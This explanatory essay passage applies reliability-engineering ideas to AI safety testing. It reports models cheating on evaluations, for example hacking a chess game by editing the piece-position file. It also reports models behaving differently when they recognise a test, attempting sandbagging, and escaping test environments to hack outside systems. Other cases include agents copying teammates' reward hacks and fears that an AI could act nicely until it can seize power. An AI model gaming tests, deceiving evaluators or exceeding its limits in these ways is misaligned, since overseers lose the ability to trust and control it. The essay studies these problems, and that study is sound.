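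Those results come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. It concludes that how a developer trains a model strongly influences how often the model tries to cheat.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win against a chess program that they could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 percent of 123 runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88 percent, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces.

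The cheating rate rose between OpenAI models in one test and stayed roughly level in another, so it can't depend on capability alone. Developers may be able to reduce cheating through training, but this also makes extrapolation harder, because the next model's rate will depend partly on training decisions they have not yet made.

### When a model recognises the test

A more capable model may also be better at recognising a test and behaving differently during it.

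Suppose that three successive models all cheat on 10 percent of tasks in real use but behave well whenever they recognise a test. If the first model recognises none of the tests, the second recognises half and the third recognises 90 percent, their measured cheating rates will be 10, 5 and 1 percent. A developer who plotted these results would see rapid improvement, although the cheating rate in real use had stayed at 10 percent.

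A model may recognise that it is being tested without knowing how to pass. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. The model tried to work out what the testers wanted, but in about 70 percent of the samples it was completely wrong about which behaviour they were measuring, so its attempts to game the test were ineffective. A more capable model might guess correctly more often, but results from one model can't show how quickly this ability grows with size.

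METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, detected more cheating by the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any public model it had evaluated before. So some of what a model does in a test is still informative, even when the model is trying to game the test.

### The dispute over future models

Researchers disagree about how much safety evidence from today's models will be worth when models become much more capable.

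The writer Holden Karnofsky is among the pessimists. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, he wishes that AI safety worked like car safety. A crash test gives a fairly good idea of a real crash, and a driver can discover a steering fault on a quiet road. He gives four reasons why a well-behaved AI may not be equally reassuring:

- It may have learned to hide its misbehaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid his drug use while winning races.
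- It may behave well only while people can still shut it down. King Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom.
- It may lack abilities that would make later models dangerous, so studying it is like studying human medicine in mice.
- Future AI may be so far beyond human ability that nobody has relevant experience, as if humanity were preparing to meet extraterrestrials.

The second reason poses the hardest problem for testing. Karnofsky compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars turned on their emissions controls only in laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators could catch this by testing the cars on ordinary roads, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take control of the world.

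Karnofsky's third reason has become weaker because researchers can now directly study models that deceive the people supervising them. Hardly any models did this when he wrote the essay. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not reliably admit it, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Karnofsky expected the shortage of deceptive models to be temporary, but feared that by the time it ended, companies would be moving too fast to use the chance to study them.

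The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, is more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that many of the problems of controlling superintelligence do not arise in models too weak to be dangerous. Developers currently improve their models by trial and error, but the first serious failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would have to get it right on the first attempt. They also could not learn enough from an AI's behaviour in harmless settings, because an AI with bad intentions could act nicely until it had a real chance to seize power. In accelerated-testing terms, MIRI expects the decisive failure mechanism to be absent from every safe test.

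In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy more gradually, over decades, as electricity did. Even if AI methods improve suddenly, organisations need time to build products and learn to use them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could move them to harder conditions only after they had proved safe in easier ones.

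They think this process will also catch dangerous systems, because an AI has to work reliably on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paper clips faster, for example, would not get more responsibility. They treat deception as an engineering problem, which developers can reduce by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. They also want defences outside the model, such as better computer security, to limit the damage from a failure.

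MIRI would reply that success on minor tasks proves little about an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such an AI has to deceive many people and monitoring systems for years, while the tools for catching it also improve. The disagreement depends on whether an AI that would cause a catastrophe also causes smaller failures that people notice first. If it does, gradual adoption gives people time to react, but if it doesn't, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about this risk.

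Narayanan and Kapoor also limit jumps in an AI's authority, while MIRI worries about jumps in its capability. A company can give an AI more authority in small stages even if its capability rises suddenly, just as an airline can keep a new pilot on short routes. This helps only if the AI can't take authority it wasn't given. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert.

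Both sides can cite these incidents. People noticed the failures before anything catastrophic happened and could respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the models exceeded the limits people had set, in tests that were supposed to be contained.

Gradual adoption does not always work, either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They use this example to explain why adoption in medicine is slow, but it also shows that an unreliable system can pass earlier tests and reach patients.

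### Finding the cause of each failure

Engineers take failed units apart to find out why they failed. AI developers can similarly read a record of what the model did and, where available, its written reasoning. Pan and colleagues, whose account of accelerated AI tests appeared earlier, sort causes of failure into four levels: faulty components, a badly controlled sequence of actions, conduct that breaks the agent's rules, and problems in a network of agents or its management. One incident can involve several levels, so if an agent escapes from a test environment, a developer needs to know both how it got out and why it kept going.

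A model's written reasoning often leaves the cause of a failure unclear. In AISI's tests, models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Metallurgists can look for the cause of a fracture by examining the metal itself. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, but they do not yet have an equally dependable way to infer a motive from it.

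Failures in real use can show developers causes that their tests have missed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43 percent of them as overeagerness, 17 percent as destructive actions and 6 percent as reward hacking, with some reports in more than one category. Nobody has verified the reports, and developers can't use them to calculate a failure rate because the collection doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

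Comparing the causes of failure between models can reveal a change that the total failure rate doesn't show. In the invented example at the start of this section, generations 3 and 4 fail almost equally often, but rule-breaking accounts for 5 percent of failures in generation 3 and 50 percent in generation 4. A developer who looked only at the total would think progress had stalled and miss the dangerous rise in rule-breaking.

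Real models also differ in how they cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models more often got around their test environment's restrictions. These differences may not come from capability, because the two companies train their models differently.

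The instructions also affect the mix. When Dreadnode's researchers listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but models shifted from searching the web to probing the test's software. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. A developer comparing the causes of failure in two models therefore has to give both the same tasks and instructions. If a new kind of cheating appears under strict instructions, it may only mean that the instructions ruled out an easier method.

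### Taking short steps

Developers can follow the engineers' rule of keeping extrapolations short by increasing capability a little at a time and testing each new model before training the next. In the invented example, the line through the first three generations predicts about 11 failures in 10,000 tasks for generation 4. The developer would find about 20, a difference that would rarely occur by chance, and could investigate before building generation 5. A developer who went straight from generation 3 to generation 5 would find more than 100.

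There is some evidence that short-range predictions can work. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, the assumption that a new model would misbehave as often as the previous one was about as accurate overall as replaying old conversations. But the study covered everyday misbehaviour from one model to the next, which is much easier to predict than the behaviour of a model several generations later.

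The steps are useful only if the tests keep up with the models. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem mathematically. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity and assume that a test can miss an ability but never wrongly detect one. The highest level detected is then a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model has passed a danger threshold by a distance Δ, and the tests have the same sensitivity k throughout that range, the chance of noticing is

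1 − exp(−kΔ)

With k = 2, the chance is 63 percent when the model is half a unit past the threshold and 86 percent when it is one unit past. With k = 0.5, those chances fall to 22 and 39 percent. If no tests exist above a certain level, the estimate stays at or below that level however dangerous the models become. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near current models' level and tests for more severe dangers. A single scale is a strong simplification, because a model can be dangerous in one way and harmless in another.

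Developers also have to decide what counts as a short step between models. R. A. Evans suggested limiting the acceleration factor to about 10, but nobody can calculate an acceleration factor between two AI models.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a similar limit on 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass each level only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the levels by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

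Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity is easy to manipulate and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that such a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

If Kaplan is right, a small change in perplexity could come with a large change in what a model can do. Limiting only the change in perplexity would then be like limiting the temperature in a test but not the voltage. More reinforcement learning could also give a model more opportunities to exploit a badly chosen reward, as the traffic program did. These are objections to the measure, not to stopping at each step to check the safeguards. A limit based on several measures would be harder to get around, but the companies would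 have to agree on what to do when the measures disagree.

### What a clean record can establish

As with microchips, a test without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate. In Dreadnode's test, one of the 22 models never cheated under ordinary instructions, but it attempted each of the 23 tasks only once. If the attempts were independent, a model that cheats 12 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 23 without cheating. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.

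An average can also hide a high cheating rate in one scenario. Gray Swan's 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra is a mean over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the others would get the same score, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would face a rate closer to 20 percent.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of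 the rest. Thousands of clean runs by single agents would not have revealed this, just as testing a compressor alone can't reveal a blocked tube elsewhere in the refrigerator.

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change, and that the affected parts then need new tests. A developer who counts the previous model's 3,000 clean runs as evidence for the new one assumes that the two fail in the same way. The extrapolation depends on this assumption, as it does on the activation energy that chip makers choose when no chip fails, and the clean runs can't confirm it.

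Training can also make a model's record look better than it should. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Suppose developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and train it until it passes. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to avoid being caught in that kind of test, in which case the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one.

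Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training, which is why Gray Swan keeps its test items private. But the risk remains if a developer repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps whichever version scores best on the private test, because this selects for passing that test even though the model was never trained on the questions.
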